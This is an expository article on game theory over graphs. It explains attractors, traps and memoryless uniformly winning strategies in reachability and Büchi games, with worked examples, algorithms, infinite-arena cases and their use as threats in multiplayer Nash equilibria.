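# Memoryless uniformly winning strategies in reachability and Büchi games, and their use as punishment threats in multiplayer equilibria

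## Games on graphs, strategies and equilibria

In a game on a graph, players move a token along the edges of a directed graph forever. At each step, the player who owns the token's current vertex chooses which outgoing edge it follows. The resulting infinite path determines who wins. The textbook *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) places these games both in automata theory and logic and in the neighbouring field of program verification and synthesis.

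Researchers study such games mainly to construct controllers automatically. One player represents the system and the other its environment. A strategy that wins against everything the environment can do describes a controller that meets its specification. Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, gives the example of a hydroelectric dam, which must never flood, whatever the weather. The dam also has to answer so many power requests that it is easier to model the game as infinite than to guess which request will be the last.

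Much of the theory concerns how simple a winning strategy can be. For the goals defined below, one simple strategy is enough. It depends only on the token's current position and wins from every starting position where winning is possible. In games with more than two players, players can also use such strategies as threats.

### Arenas, plays and strategies

The game is played on an *arena*, a directed graph, finite or infinite, in which every vertex has at least one successor and belongs to the player who moves there. Requiring a successor is a convenience that ensures a move is always possible. A *play* is an infinite path v₀v₁v₂… through the arena, and a *history* is a finite initial part of a play.

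Many treatments assume a finite arena. *Arena-independent Memory Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Reachability Games* (Main, 2023) also allows infinite arenas, but there a strategy that stores information about every vertex is no longer a finite object.

The arena below has ten vertices and three players, and it will serve as the running example.

| Vertex | Owner | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | player 1 | *u*, *y* |
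| *x* | player 1 | *q*, *z* |
| *g* | player 1 | *p*, *h* |
| *u* | player 2 | *x*, *n* |
| *y* | player 2 | *z*, *h* |
| *h* | player 2 | *g*, *p* |
| *z* | player 3 | *p*, *n* |
| *p* | anyone | *p* |
| *q* | anyone | *q* |
| *n* | anyone | *n* |

Player 1 wants the token to reach *p*, and players 2 and 3 want it to reach *q*. No player has *n* as a target. The only edge from each of *p*, *q* and *n* is a loop back to itself, so it doesn't matter which player owns them. A path leads from *s* to every other vertex. Apart from the three loops, the only cycle is between *g* and *h*, so every play either settles in *p*, *q* or *n* or alternates between *g* and *h* forever.

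A *strategy* for a player is a function that assigns to every history ending at one of that player's vertices a successor of that vertex, so the choice may depend on the whole history. Even in this small arena, Player 1 has infinitely many strategies, because the token can pass through *g* any number of times and Player 1 may move differently each time.

A *memoryless* strategy picks each move based only on the current vertex. It consists of one outgoing edge for each vertex the player owns, so player 1 has eight such strategies (two moves at each of three vertices), player 2 also has eight, and player 3 has two. Bertrand and colleagues call these strategies "positional" and Brice calls them "stationary", while Alluwaym, Main and Schewe (2026), in *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games*, let a memoryless strategy draw its moves at random and reserve "positional" for deterministic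 ones. Here "memoryless" alone always means deterministic, and strategies that also depend only on the current vertex but draw their moves at random are called *memoryless randomised*.

Between the two extremes lie the *finite-memory* strategies. A *Mealy machine*, which is a finite automaton with outputs, computes such a strategy. In Main's definition it consists of

- a finite set M of memory states, one of which is the initial state;
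- an update function M × V → M, which gives the new state once the machine has read a vertex (V is the set of all vertices);
- a next-move function, which gives the move for each memory state and each vertex the player owns.

The size of the machine is its number of states, and a memoryless strategy is the case of size one.

Suppose player 3 must move from *z* to *n* if the token came through *x*, and to *p* otherwise. The histories *s*, *u*, *x*, *z* and *s*, *y*, *z* end at the same vertex but require different moves, so no memoryless strategy can implement this rule. A machine with two states is enough. It starts in the first state, switches to the second when it reads *x*, and stays there. At *z* it outputs *p* in the first state and *n* in the second.

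Main's machines read vertices, whereas other writers let them read edges. In a finite arena both kinds compute the same strategies, although converting an edge-reading machine into a vertex-reading one can multiply its size by the number of vertices. In an infinite arena edge-reading machines are strictly more powerful. They can detect that the token has just followed a self-loop. To do the same, a vertex-reading machine may have to remember the previous vertex, and there are infinitely many possibilities. Main's results are stronger because they hold even for vertex-reading machines.

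A strategy for each player and a starting vertex determine exactly one play, called the *outcome*. Suppose player 1 moves from *s* to *y* and from *g* to *p*, and player 2 moves from *y* to *h* and from *h* to *g*. The outcome from *s* is then *s*, *y*, *h*, *g*, *p*, *p*, *p*, ... If player 1 changes only the move at *g*, to *h*, the token ends up alternating between *h* and *g* forever. Both outcomes are *lassos*, plays made of a finite path followed by a cycle repeated forever. In a finite arena, memoryless strategies always produce lassos, because the token must eventually return to a vertex it has visited, and from then on it repeats the same cycle.

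### Four objectives

A player's *objective* is the set of plays that the player wins. The four objectives used here are all defined in terms of a set T of target vertices.

- *Reachability*: the play visits T at least once, so v_k ∈ T for some k.
- *Safety*: the play never visits T.
- *Büchi*: the play visits T infinitely often, so for every k there is some ℓ ≥ k with v_ℓ ∈ T.
- *Co-Büchi*: the play visits T only finitely often, possibly not at all.

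For a given T, every play satisfies exactly one of reachability and safety, and exactly one of Büchi and co-Büchi. (Alluwaym and colleagues define safety as staying inside a set S, which is equivalent when T is the complement of S.) Brihaye, Goeminne and colleagues (2023), in *Reachability Games and Friends*, call reachability objectives arguably the most basic ones in the theory. The Büchi objective is the natural next step, since a dam should keep supplying power rather than supply it only once.

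Bertrand and colleagues call an objective *prefix independent* if adding or removing a finite beginning never changes who wins. Büchi and co-Büchi objectives have this property, but reachability and safety objectives in general do not. For example, a play that visits T only at its first vertex satisfies the reachability and co-Büchi objectives and fails the other two. If we delete that vertex, the play no longer satisfies the reachability objective, but it still satisfies the co-Büchi objective and fails the Büchi objective.

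In the running example, the reachability and Büchi objectives coincide. A token that reaches *p* stays there, so a play visits *p* infinitely often exactly when it visits *p* at least once. The same holds for *q*.

### Winning from each vertex and winning from all of them

In a game between two players with directly opposed interests, the *first player* is the one whose objective is stated, and the *second player* is the opponent, who wins exactly the plays that the first player loses. If the first player has a reachability objective, the second has the safety objective for the same target. If the first has a Büchi objective, the second has the corresponding co-Büchi objective. Studying both players in reachability and Büchi games therefore covers all four objectives.

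A player's strategy is *winning from a vertex* v if the player wins every play that starts at v and follows the strategy. A player's *winning region* is the set of vertices from which that player has a winning strategy. The two players' winning regions are disjoint, because if both had a winning strategy from v, the play in which each follows their own would both satisfy and fail the first player's objective.

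A game is *determined* if every vertex lies in one of the two regions. A theorem that Brice credits to Martin (1975) guarantees this for turn-based games in which both players see everything and the objective is a Borel set, which is roughly a set of plays that one can build from conditions on finite histories using complements and countable unions. All four objectives are simple sets of this kind. Rock-paper-scissors is not determined, as Bertrand and colleagues point out, because every fixed choice loses to some reply, but the theorem does not apply to it because the players move simultaneously.

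Determinacy makes threats possible because if a player cannot guarantee a win from some vertex, the opposition can guarantee that player's defeat from there. Martin's theorem establishes that winning strategies exist but does not restrict their form, so they might depend on the whole history.

There is a second gap, and it is easy to miss. Compare two statements about a player's winning region:

1. For every vertex in the region, there is a memoryless strategy that wins from that vertex.
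2. There is one memoryless strategy that wins from every vertex in the region.

A strategy of the second sort is *uniformly winning*. Without the word "memoryless", the two statements would be equivalent, because a history includes its first vertex, so a player could use the strategy made for that start. A memoryless strategy cannot do this because it has no access to the starting vertex.

An example shows how the first statement can hold while the second fails. Let *a* and *b* both lead to *c*, let the first player choose at *c* between *d* and *e*, and let *d* and *e* loop on themselves. The first player wins exactly two plays, the one from *a* through *c* to *d* and the one from *b* through *c* to *e*. The memoryless strategy that moves to *d* wins from *a*, and the one that moves to *e* wins from *b*, but no single memoryless strategy wins from both. The objective is contrived, since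 it makes the right move at *c* depend on where the play began.

Definitions of positional determinacy differ in the literature. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) requires only the first statement. Bertrand and colleagues name the two properties separately and call the uniform one stronger, but add that in most cases an objective has both or neither. The distinction matters in other models, such as the reachability games with chance moves and countably many vertices that Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues study in *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games*. In those games, the memory that good strategies need depends in part on whether one strategy must work from every starting vertex.

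Uniformly winning strategies are the useful kind for threats. Players don't know in advance where another player will break an agreement, so the response must work wherever the token is.

### Several players, each with their own goal

Real systems often have more than two components, and these are not always opponents. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Infinite Multiplayer Games* (2008) links the growing interest in the general case to the modelling of distributed systems. Brice's dam, for instance, belongs to an electricity grid with a grid operator, many consumers and rival producers, each with its own interests. Treating each component as the opponent of all the others rules out cooperation between them, as Alluwaym and colleagues note.

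With several players, the *Nash equilibrium*, which Brice traces to Nash (1951), usually replaces the winning strategy. It is a choice of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. If each player either wins or loses every play, a player who wins the outcome has nothing more to gain, so the strategies form an equilibrium exactly when each player who loses the outcome also loses every other play from the same starting vertex in which the remaining players keep to their strategies.

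A strategy prescribes a move after every history, including histories that the chosen strategies never produce. It therefore already includes the player's reaction to a deviation, and a player can keep to the same strategy while responding to a deviation with different moves. Threats rely on these prescribed reactions. The stricter notion of subgame-perfect equilibrium also constrains them, because it requires the strategies to form an equilibrium after every history.

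A Nash equilibrium need not be good for any player. Main recalls that the same game, from the same starting vertex, can have one equilibrium in which all players win and another in which none do. So the interesting problem is to determine which plays can be outcomes of equilibria.

The *coalition game for player i* connects the two kinds of game. It keeps the arena and player *i*'s objective and merges all the other players into a single opponent. Player *i* becomes the first player, and the merged opponent becomes the second. In the running arena this gives three two-player games (leaving out *p*, *q* and *n*, where there is nothing to choose):

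| Coalition game for | First player owns | Second player owns | First player's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| player 1 | *s*, *x*, *g* | *u*, *y*, *h*, *z* | *p* |
| player 2 | *u*, *y*, *h* | *s*, *x*, *g*, *z* | *q* |
| player 3 | *z* | *s*, *x*, *g*, *u*, *y*, *h* | *q* |

The "first player" in a coalition game can therefore be someone other than player 1. In the second row, the first player is player 2, and player 1 is part of the opposition. Players 2 and 3 both want the token to reach *q*, yet in the coalition game for player 2, player 3 helps to keep it away. The coalition game represents the worst that the others could do to a player, whether or not they would want to do it.

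The first step is to solve, for each player, a two-player game against the coalition of all the others, whose strategy then serves as a threat. Solving each game means finding both winning regions and, above all, a memoryless uniformly winning strategy for the coalition. The tools are attractors, the sets from which a player can force a visit to a target, and traps, the sets that one player cannot leave if the other keeps the play inside. The players then agree on a play, and if one of them leaves it, all the others switch to the coalition's strategy against that player. A deviator gets no more than "the outcome which she can guarantee on her own", as *Nash Equilibrium in Generalised Muller Games* puts it. Main follows this order, as do Bruyère's lecture slides, *Nash Equilibria and Subgame Perfect Equilibria in Reachability Games*, where the players also care how quickly they reach their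 targets.

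## Reachability and safety games: one strategy that wins everywhere

The coalition game for player 1 in the running arena is a reachability game, with player 1 as the first player, players 2 and 3 together as the second player, and *p* as the only vertex in the target set T.

We can solve such a game by working backwards from the target. We start with the vertices in T, where the first player has already won. We then add the vertices from which the first player can force the token into T on the next move, then those from which the first player can force it into the set built so far, and so on until there are no more to add. The first player wins from every vertex in the final set, and the second player wins from all the others. Each player needs only one memoryless strategy to win from every vertex where that player can win, but the two strategies work for different reasons.

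### Working backwards from the target

For any set X of vertices, let Pre(X) be the set that contains

- every vertex of the first player with at least one successor in X, and
- every vertex of the second player with all its successors in X.

These are exactly the vertices from which the first player can force the token into X on the next move, no matter who makes that move. The stages of the backward search are

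A(0) = T and A(k+1) = T ∪ Pre(A(k)).

Every stage contains the one before it. If the arena has n vertices and T is not empty, the stages stop growing after at most n − 1 steps, because each step before that adds at least one vertex. The largest stage, A, is the first player's *attractor* of T. The *rank* of a vertex in A is the number of the first stage that contains it.

In the running arena, stage 0 is {*p*}. Stage 1 adds *g*, because player 1 can move from there to *p*. It doesn't add *h* or *z*, although both have an edge to *p*, because the second player can move elsewhere. Stage 2 adds *h*, whose two successors *g* and *p* are now both in the set. Stage 3 adds nothing, because the second player can still move from *y* to *z* and from *z* to *n*, and none of *s*, *x* and *u* has an edge into the set. So the attractor is {*p*, *g*, *h*}, with ranks 0, 1 and 2.

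Outside T, the rank of a vertex in the attractor is one more than the lowest rank among its successors if the vertex belongs to the first player, and one more than the highest if it belongs to the second. The rank is therefore the number of steps to the target when the first player tries to reach it as soon as possible and the second player tries to delay this as long as possible. From *h*, the second player could move straight to *p* and lose after one step, but going through *g* delays the loss to the second step.

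The attractor satisfies the equation A = T ∪ Pre(A). Other sets may satisfy it too (the set of all vertices always does), but the attractor is the smallest. The textbook chapter *Infinite Games* (Mazala, 2002), which proves the results for reachability games in full, leaves this as an exercise. The second player's half of the proof uses only the equation.

Mazala's arenas may also contain dead ends, and a player who has to move from a dead end normally loses. We exclude dead ends here without loss of generality. For each player, we compute the attractor of the *empty* set, which in an arena with dead ends consists of the vertices from which that player can force the other into a dead end. We award those vertices to that player and delete them. Every remaining vertex has a remaining successor, and the same player wins from it as before.

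### A linear-time algorithm

Recomputing each stage from scratch could mean going through all the edges n − 1 times. We need to look at each edge only once if, for every vertex of the second player, we count how many of its outgoing edges are already known to lead into the attractor.

1. Give every target vertex rank 0 and put it in a queue. Set all counters to 0.
2. Take the next vertex *v* from the queue and go through the edges that enter it. Ignore an edge if it comes from a vertex that already has a rank.
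3. If the edge comes from a first player's vertex, give that vertex a rank one higher than the rank of *v*, and put it in the queue.
4. If the edge comes from a second player's vertex, add 1 to its counter. Once the counter equals the vertex's number of outgoing edges, give the vertex a rank one higher than the rank of *v*, and put it in the queue.
5. Stop when the queue is empty.

The queue releases vertices in order of rank. A first player's vertex therefore gets its rank from its lowest-ranked successor, and a second player's vertex gets its rank from its highest-ranked successor, which is the last to leave the queue. The algorithm does the following on the running arena.

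| Vertex from the queue | Edges into it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, rank 0 | from *g*, *h*, *z*, *p* | *g* gets rank 1; the counters of *h* and *z* rise to 1 |
| *g*, rank 1 | from *h* | the counter of *h* rises to 2, so *h* gets rank 2 |
| *h*, rank 2 | from *g*, *y* | *g* already has a rank; the counter of *y* rises to 1 |

After that the queue is empty, and the algorithm has used only 7 of the arena's 17 edges. The counters of *y* and *z* have stopped at 1 out of 2, so each of these vertices has one edge into the attractor and one that avoids it.

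Each vertex enters the queue at most once, so the running time is proportional to the number of edges m. The literature often gives the bound as O(n + m), but Bertrand and colleagues note that this is the same as O(m) when every vertex has a successor. They also point out that the bound treats adding 1 to a counter as a single operation. A Turing machine handles numbers digit by digit, which adds a logarithmic factor.

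The algorithm also yields the strategies with almost no extra computation. In step 3, we record *v* as the first player's move. When the algorithm ends, each of the second player's unranked vertices has an unranked successor, and the second player can move there.

Bertrand and colleagues find it hard to say who deserves credit for the method, because the problem arises naturally in several fields. They mention Beeri and Bernstein, who used it in 1979 to draw inferences in database theory, and Arnold and Crubillé, who used it in 1988 to compute least fixed points. In terms of inference, a vertex of the second player is like a conclusion that requires all its premises, while a vertex of the first player requires only one.

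### Outside the attractor, the second player only has to stay there

A set X of vertices is a *trap* for the first player if

- every first player's vertex in X has all its successors in X, and
- every second player's vertex in X has at least one successor in X.

The first player cannot leave a trap, and the second player can choose not to. (In *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) the same sets go by the name of closed sets.)

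The complement of the attractor A is a trap for the first player. To prove this, we check the two conditions for a trap at any vertex *v* outside A. Since A = T ∪ Pre(A), *v* is not in Pre(A). If *v* belongs to the first player, it has no successor in A, because even one would put *v* in Pre(A). If *v* belongs to the second player, it has at least one successor outside A, because otherwise *v* would be in Pre(A).

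Now let the second player follow any strategy that moves from vertices outside A only to vertices outside A. The trap property guarantees that such a move always exists. If a play starts outside A, the second player never moves the token into A, and the first player cannot. Since T lies inside A, the play never visits the target.

Main states this as a lemma about the safety player's winning region. Any strategy, however much of the history it uses, wins from every vertex of the region if it keeps the token in the region whenever it can. A memoryless one assigns a fixed successor outside A to each of the second player's vertices outside A, and any successor to those inside. Its choices don't depend on where the play started, so the same strategy works from every starting vertex in the region. They don't depend on earlier moves either, so if a play enters the trap after the second player has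 been following some other strategy, the second player can switch to this one at that point and keep the token away from T from then on.

In the running arena the trap is {*s*, *x*, *u*, *y*, *z*, *q*, *n*}. Player 1 owns *s* and *x*, whose successors are all in the trap. The second player owns *u*, *y* and *z*. Both moves from *u* stay in the trap, so the rule constrains the second player only at *y*, where the move must be to *z* rather than *h*, and at *z*, where it must be to *n* rather than *p*. The moves at *u* and *h* are free, so four of the second player's sixteen memoryless strategies are uniformly winning.

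A memoryless strategy wins from every vertex of the trap if and only if it follows this rule. If it moves from a vertex in the trap into the attractor, it loses from that vertex, because the first player can force a visit to T from the attractor.

Player 2 controls vertex *y* and player 3 controls *z*, so they have to play their parts of the same strategy. If player 2 moves from *y* to *z* and player 3 then moves to *p*, player 1 wins.

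The argument also gives determinacy without Martin's theorem. The first player wins from every vertex of A (proved below), and the second player wins from every vertex outside A. No vertex can lie in both winning regions, so the first player's winning region is A and the second player's is its complement.

Smaller traps can be useful too. For example, {*z*, *n*} is a trap for player 1 that doesn't contain *p*, and the second player can see that it is safe without computing any attractor. The second player wins from every trap that avoids the target, so the complement of the attractor is the largest such trap. A trap is also an arena, because each of its vertices still has a successor after we delete all the vertices outside it. Methods that solve harder games piece by piece rely on this.

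### Inside the attractor, the first player has to make progress

Player 1 can stay inside the attractor forever and still not win. Of the vertices in {*p*, *g*, *h*}, player 1 owns only *g*, and both moves from *g* stay inside. If player 1 always moves from *g* to *h*, player 2 can always move from *h* back to *g*. The token then alternates between *g* and *h* forever and never reaches *p*, even though player 1 could have won from either vertex.

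The first player's strategy is to lower the rank at every move. By the definition of the stages, each of the first player's vertices of rank k + 1 has a successor of rank at most k, and the strategy moves to such a successor. At a second player's vertex of rank k + 1, all successors have rank at most k, so every move lowers the rank. A play that starts at rank k thus reaches T within k steps. This strategy is memoryless and uniformly winning. In the running arena, a memoryless strategy for Player 1 is uniformly winning exactly when it moves from *g* to *p*. Player 1 can make any move at *s* and *x*, where the game is lost anyway, so four of the eight memoryless strategies are uniformly winning.

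Lowering the rank at every step is sufficient for winning but not always necessary. Suppose that the first player can move from *a* either to the target or to *b*, and that the only edge from *b* leads to the target. Then *a* and *b* both have rank 1, so moving from *a* to *b* does not lower the rank, but the play still reaches the target on the next step.

In a finite arena, a memoryless strategy for the first player that keeps the token in the attractor until it reaches the target T can be tested by deleting the moves the strategy doesn't use. The strategy is uniformly winning if and only if the remaining graph has no cycle that lies in the attractor and avoids T. If there is such a cycle, the second player can keep the token on it forever. Otherwise, the token can't revisit a vertex before reaching T, so it must enter T after finitely many moves. The cycle between *g* and *h* remains if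 the strategy moves from *g* to *h*, but disappears if it moves from *g* to *p*.

So checking a strategy for the first player takes more work than checking one for the second. For the second player, it is enough to check at each vertex that the chosen move stays in the trap. The first player's moves have to be checked together, because two moves that are each fine alone can form a cycle when combined.

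If the objective is safety rather than reachability, the players exchange these tasks. Let player 1 now want to avoid *p*, so that the coalition of players 2 and 3 wants to reach it. The coalition's attractor of *p* contains *h* and *z* at rank 1 and *y* and *g* at rank 2, where *g* is included because player 1 can only move from it to *p* or *h*. The coalition has to make progress, so at *h* it must move to *p*. If it always moves to *g* instead, player 1 can return to *h* each time and *p* is never visited. Player 1 wins from *s*, *x*, *u*, *q* and *n* by moving from *s* to *u* and from *x* to *q*. A coalition therefore needs a rank-lowering strategy to threaten a player who has a safety objective, whereas it only needs to stay in a trap to threaten one who has a reachability objective.

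### Infinite arenas and ordinal ranks

In an infinite arena, the numbered stages may miss some vertices from which the first player wins. Main gives an example in which the second player owns a vertex v∞ with edges to infinitely many vertices v₁, v₂, v₃, …. The first player can move from v₁ to the target and from every other v_k to the vertex before it, so v_k has rank k.

The first player wins from v∞, since the second player has to move to some v_k, and from there the play reaches the target in k steps. But v∞ is not in A(k) for any finite k. It can enter only after all its successors have, and since v_k only enters at stage k, some successors are still missing at every finite stage.

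The remedy is to continue counting. *Ordinals* are an extension of the natural numbers in which ω comes right after 0, 1, 2, ..., followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. For every ordinal α, let

A(α) = T ∪ Pre(the union of all earlier stages).

For finite α this gives the same stages as before. At stage ω, the union of the earlier stages contains every v_k, so v∞ enters and has rank ω. (Mazala and Bertrand et al. define stage ω as only the union, so v∞ enters at stage ω + 1, but this changes only the numbering.) The process must stop at some ordinal, because eventually there are no vertices left to add.

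At a vertex of rank ω, the first player is certain to reach the target, but there is no bound on how many moves this takes until the second player has moved. After that move, the rank is finite and the remaining number of moves is bounded. A vertex whose only edge leads to v∞ has rank ω + 1, because the token moves once more before the second player has to choose. If the second player first chooses the length of the token's path to v∞ and then chooses again at v∞, the starting vertex has rank ω·2. The lack of a bound does not affect who wins, but it matters once the players care how quickly they reach their targets.

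The first player still wins by lowering the rank, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, although one that starts at ω can be arbitrarily long. The cycle test no longer works, since in an infinite arena the token can avoid the target forever without repeating a vertex.

Bertrand and colleagues note that the numbered stages are enough, without infinite ranks, for an infinite arena in which every vertex has finitely many successors. Only the second player's vertices need to meet this condition, because a first player's vertex enters as soon as one successor is in, however many others there are. If a second player's vertex has finitely many successors, all with finite ranks, it enters at the stage after the highest of those ranks.

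The argument for the second player carries over to infinite arenas. The attractor still satisfies A = T ∪ Pre(A), and the proof that its complement is a trap used only this equation, not ranks or the number of vertices. A play still stays in the trap, because its moves come one after another and none of them can be the first to leave. Suppose v∞ has an additional edge to a vertex *d* whose only edge is a loop. Then v∞ is not in the attractor, and the second player wins from it by moving to *d*, even though infinitely many of the other moves lose. The only new ingredient is the axiom of choice, which we generally need to pick successors at infinitely many vertices at once.

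### Zermelo, König and Kalmár

Mazala proves all of this for arbitrary arenas, with ordinal stages and a memoryless strategy for each player. The ideas are much older. Bertrand and colleagues describe the attractor as inspired by backward induction, which they attribute to Zermelo's 1913 article on chess. But Schwalbe and Walker found no backward induction in that article (*Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, 1997). They think the first proof by backward induction may be in von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book.

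Zermelo was most interested in how long a player in a winning position needs to win. He claimed that it never takes more moves than the game has positions. Otherwise, he argued, some position would occur twice, and the player could win sooner by playing at its first occurrence as they would at the second. König objected in 1927 that this assumes the opponent also plays the same way both times. Ranks make that assumption unnecessary. When the first player follows a rank-lowering strategy, the rank falls with every move, including the opponent's, so no position can occur twice before play reaches the target.

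König allowed infinitely many positions, as in chess on an infinite board, but only finitely many moves from each. Under this assumption, he proved a conjecture of von Neumann's that for every winning position there is a number N such that the player can force a win within N moves. Finite ranks therefore suffice in this case.

Kalmár removed the last restriction in an article of 1928/29, and his version is close to the modern one. According to Schwalbe and Walker, he characterised a player's winning positions as the smallest set closed under two rules, which are the two conditions in the definition of Pre. He measured the length of a win by a possibly infinite ordinal, and he distinguished strategies that depend only on the current position from strategies that depend on the whole history. In his games, a play that goes on forever is a draw. A safety objective counts such plays as wins for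 the second player, so the second player's winning region corresponds to the positions that are draws or second-player wins in Kalmár's sense.

In his summary, Kalmár gives a tactic for each type of position that "depends only on the game", and so apparently not on where the play begins. If this reading is right, he already had uniformly winning memoryless strategies for both players in arbitrary arenas, some seventy years before Zielonka introduced the terms "attractor" and "trap".

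## Büchi and co-Büchi games: solving by repeated attractors

A second player who opposes a reachability objective loses as soon as the token reaches the target. Against a Büchi objective, the second player can allow some visits to the target, as long as they eventually stop. The second player can therefore win from more vertices than in the reachability game, but staying inside the winning region no longer guarantees a win.

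For example, suppose player 1 wants to visit *g* infinitely often in the running arena. The second player can break the only cycle through *g* by moving from *h* to *p*, and so wins from every vertex. Every strategy of the second player therefore stays inside the winning region, including the one that always moves from *h* to *g*. That strategy loses from *h*, because player 1 can return to *h* each time.

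The second player now has to make progress, much as the first player does in a reachability game. Progress is hard to define here because the goal is for visits to the target set to stop.

### Deleting the arena in layers

The standard method computes attractors for both players in turn, with each round restricted to the part of the arena that is left. The second player's attractor is defined like the first player's, with the roles exchanged.

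1. Compute the first player's attractor of the remaining target vertices. The *core* is the set of remaining vertices outside it, from which the first player cannot force even one more visit.
2. If the core is empty, stop.
3. Compute the second player's attractor of the core. This is the next *layer*. Delete it and return to step 1.

The vertices left after each deletion form a trap, and therefore still an arena. The second player wins from every deleted vertex, and the first player wins from all the others. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman (2008) call this the classical algorithm in *Algorithms for Büchi Games*.

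The following arena needs two layers.

| Vertex | Owner | Possible moves | Target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* | second player | *c* | no |
| *t1* | first player | *c* | yes |
| *d* | first player | *t1*, *d* | no |
| *t2* | second player | *d*, *e* | yes |
| *e* | first player | *t2*, *k* | no |
| *k* | first player | *k* | yes |

In the first round, the first player's attractor contains the three target vertices and also *d* and *e*, which each have an edge to a target vertex. Only *c* is left out, so the core is {*c*}. The second player's attractor of the core adds *t1*, whose only edge leads to *c*. It doesn't add *d*, because the first player can stay there. The first layer is {*c*, *t1*}.

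In the second round, the edge from *d* to *t1* is gone, so *d* has only its loop. The first player's attractor of {*t2*, *k*} adds *e* but not *d*, so the core is {*d*}. The second player can move from *t2* to *d*, so *t2* joins the layer, but *e* stays out because the first player can move from there to *k*. The second layer is {*d*, *t2*}.

Only *e* and *k* remain. The first player can force a visit to *k* from both, so the core is empty and the algorithm stops.

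One round is not enough because it misses the vertex *d*. In the original arena the first player can force a visit to the target from *d* by moving to *t1*, but the token then goes to *c* and never visits the target again. The algorithm can identify *d* as losing only after it has removed *t1*.

### The second player's strategy

Give each deleted vertex its rank in the second player's attractor of the core of its layer, so that the core has rank 0. The second player's strategy is as follows:

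- from a vertex in a core, move to a vertex in the same core;
- from any other deleted vertex, move to a vertex of lower rank in the same layer;
- from a vertex that the algorithm never deletes, move anywhere.

The first two kinds of move always exist, because a core is a trap for the first player in that round's arena and the ranks come from an attractor.

To prove that the strategy wins, we follow the pair (layer, rank) along a play, comparing layers first and ranks only within the same layer. The pair never rises:

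- From a core vertex of the second player, the strategy stays in the core, so the pair stays the same.
- From a core vertex of the first player, every edge leads either to the same core or to a layer deleted earlier, so the pair stays the same or falls.
- From a second player's vertex outside the core, the strategy lowers the rank, so the pair falls.
- From a first player's vertex outside the core, every edge leads either to a lower rank in the same layer or to an earlier layer, so the pair falls.

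Target vertices are never in a core, because they belong to the first player's attractor from the start. So the pair decreases after every visit to the target. Since the pair never increases, the token cannot return to the same target vertex, and a play visits the target at most as many times as there are target vertices in the layers.

The strategy is memoryless because each vertex lies in at most one layer and has one prescribed move. It is uniformly winning because the proof doesn't depend on where the play starts.

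In the example, the pairs are (1, 0) for *c*, (1, 1) for *t1*, (2, 0) for *d* and (2, 1) for *t2*. The second player's only real choice is at *t2*, where the strategy moves to *d*. The first player may then stay at *d* forever or move to *t1*, from which the token goes to *c*. A play that starts at *t2* therefore visits the target at most twice.

The first player decides when the second of these visits happens, and can wait at *d* for any number of steps first. The strategy therefore limits the number of visits but not the time of the last one, because {*d*} is a trap only after the first layer has been removed. In the original arena, the first player can leave {*d*}, which gains one more visit but moves the play to a lower layer, where fewer visits are left.

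### The first player's strategy on what remains

When the algorithm stops, the first player can force a visit to the target from every remaining vertex without leaving the remaining arena. The second player cannot leave this arena, because any second-player vertex with an edge into a removed layer would have been in the second player's attractor and so removed with that layer.

The first player therefore moves to vertices of lower rank in the last round's attractor until the token reaches a target vertex. If the first player owns that vertex, they can move to any remaining vertex. The token stays in the remaining arena after each visit, so the first player can force infinitely many visits. This strategy is also memoryless and uniformly winning. Together, the two strategies show that every Büchi game is determined.

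The ranks must come from the last round. In the first round, *e* has rank 1 because of its edges to *t2* and *k*, and either move would win a reachability game. In the Büchi game, the move to *t2* loses because the second player replies with *d*, so the first player has to move to *k*.

*Rabin Games Revisited* (2026) describes the computation from the first player's side, without deleting any vertices. The computation repeatedly shrinks the target, keeping only the target vertices from which the first player can force a return to the current target. In the example, *t1* drops out of the target first, since its only edge leads to *c*. Then *t2* drops out, because the second player can move to *d*, from which the first player can reach only *t1*. That leaves *k*, whose attractor is {*e*, *k*}.

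The same idea gives a formula. With Pre as before, the first player's winning region is the largest set X that satisfies

X = the first player's attractor of T ∩ Pre(X).

*Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) writes this as a least fixpoint for the attractor inside a greatest fixpoint for X. The formula is compact, but the layers are more useful to the second player, who can derive a strategy from them.

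If the first player has a co-Büchi objective, the players exchange roles. The first player follows the layered strategy, and the opponent tries to force infinitely many visits to the target set.

### Checking a strategy, alone or as a coalition

In a finite arena, a version of the cycle test for reachability games works for both players' memoryless strategies. Each player's strategy must keep the play inside that player's winning region. Every cycle that the strategy still allows there must contain a target vertex if the strategy is the first player's, and no such cycle may contain one if it is the second player's.

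For the second player, this is a stricter test than in reachability games, where it was enough to check each move separately. The difference matters when the second player is a coalition. Suppose player 2 can move from *a* to *b* or to a vertex *q* whose only outgoing edge is a loop, player 3 can move from *b* to *a* or to *q*, and player 1 wants to visit *b* infinitely often. Each coalition member can safely move to the other's vertex if the other then moves to *q*. But if neither moves to *q*, the token alternates between *a* and *b* forever and player 1 wins, so the coalition has to agree on one strategy.

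### Infinite arenas need infinitely many layers

In an infinite arena, the algorithm may delete infinitely many layers and still not have found all the vertices from which the second player wins. Consider an arena in which the first player owns every vertex and the target consists of t₁, t₂, t₃, …. For every i ≥ 1 there are the following moves:

- from xᵢ to xᵢ₊₁ or to tᵢ;
- from tᵢ to dᵢ;
- from dᵢ to itself or, if i > 1, to tᵢ₋₁.

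The first round deletes d₁ and t₁, the second deletes d₂ and t₂, and so on. Every xᵢ survives these rounds because the first player can still walk along the x's to a target vertex that the algorithm has not yet deleted. After all the numbered rounds, only the x's remain. They form an infinite path without target vertices, so they make up layer ω, the first layer after the numbered ones.

The first player can leave this path at any xᵢ or follow it forever. If they leave at xᵢ, the play visits the target at most i times, and if they never leave, it does not visit the target at all. Every play therefore visits the target finitely often, but no single number bounds the visits in all plays from x₁.

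No vertex in this arena has more than two successors. Such a restriction removes the need for infinite ranks in a single attractor, but not the need for infinite layers.

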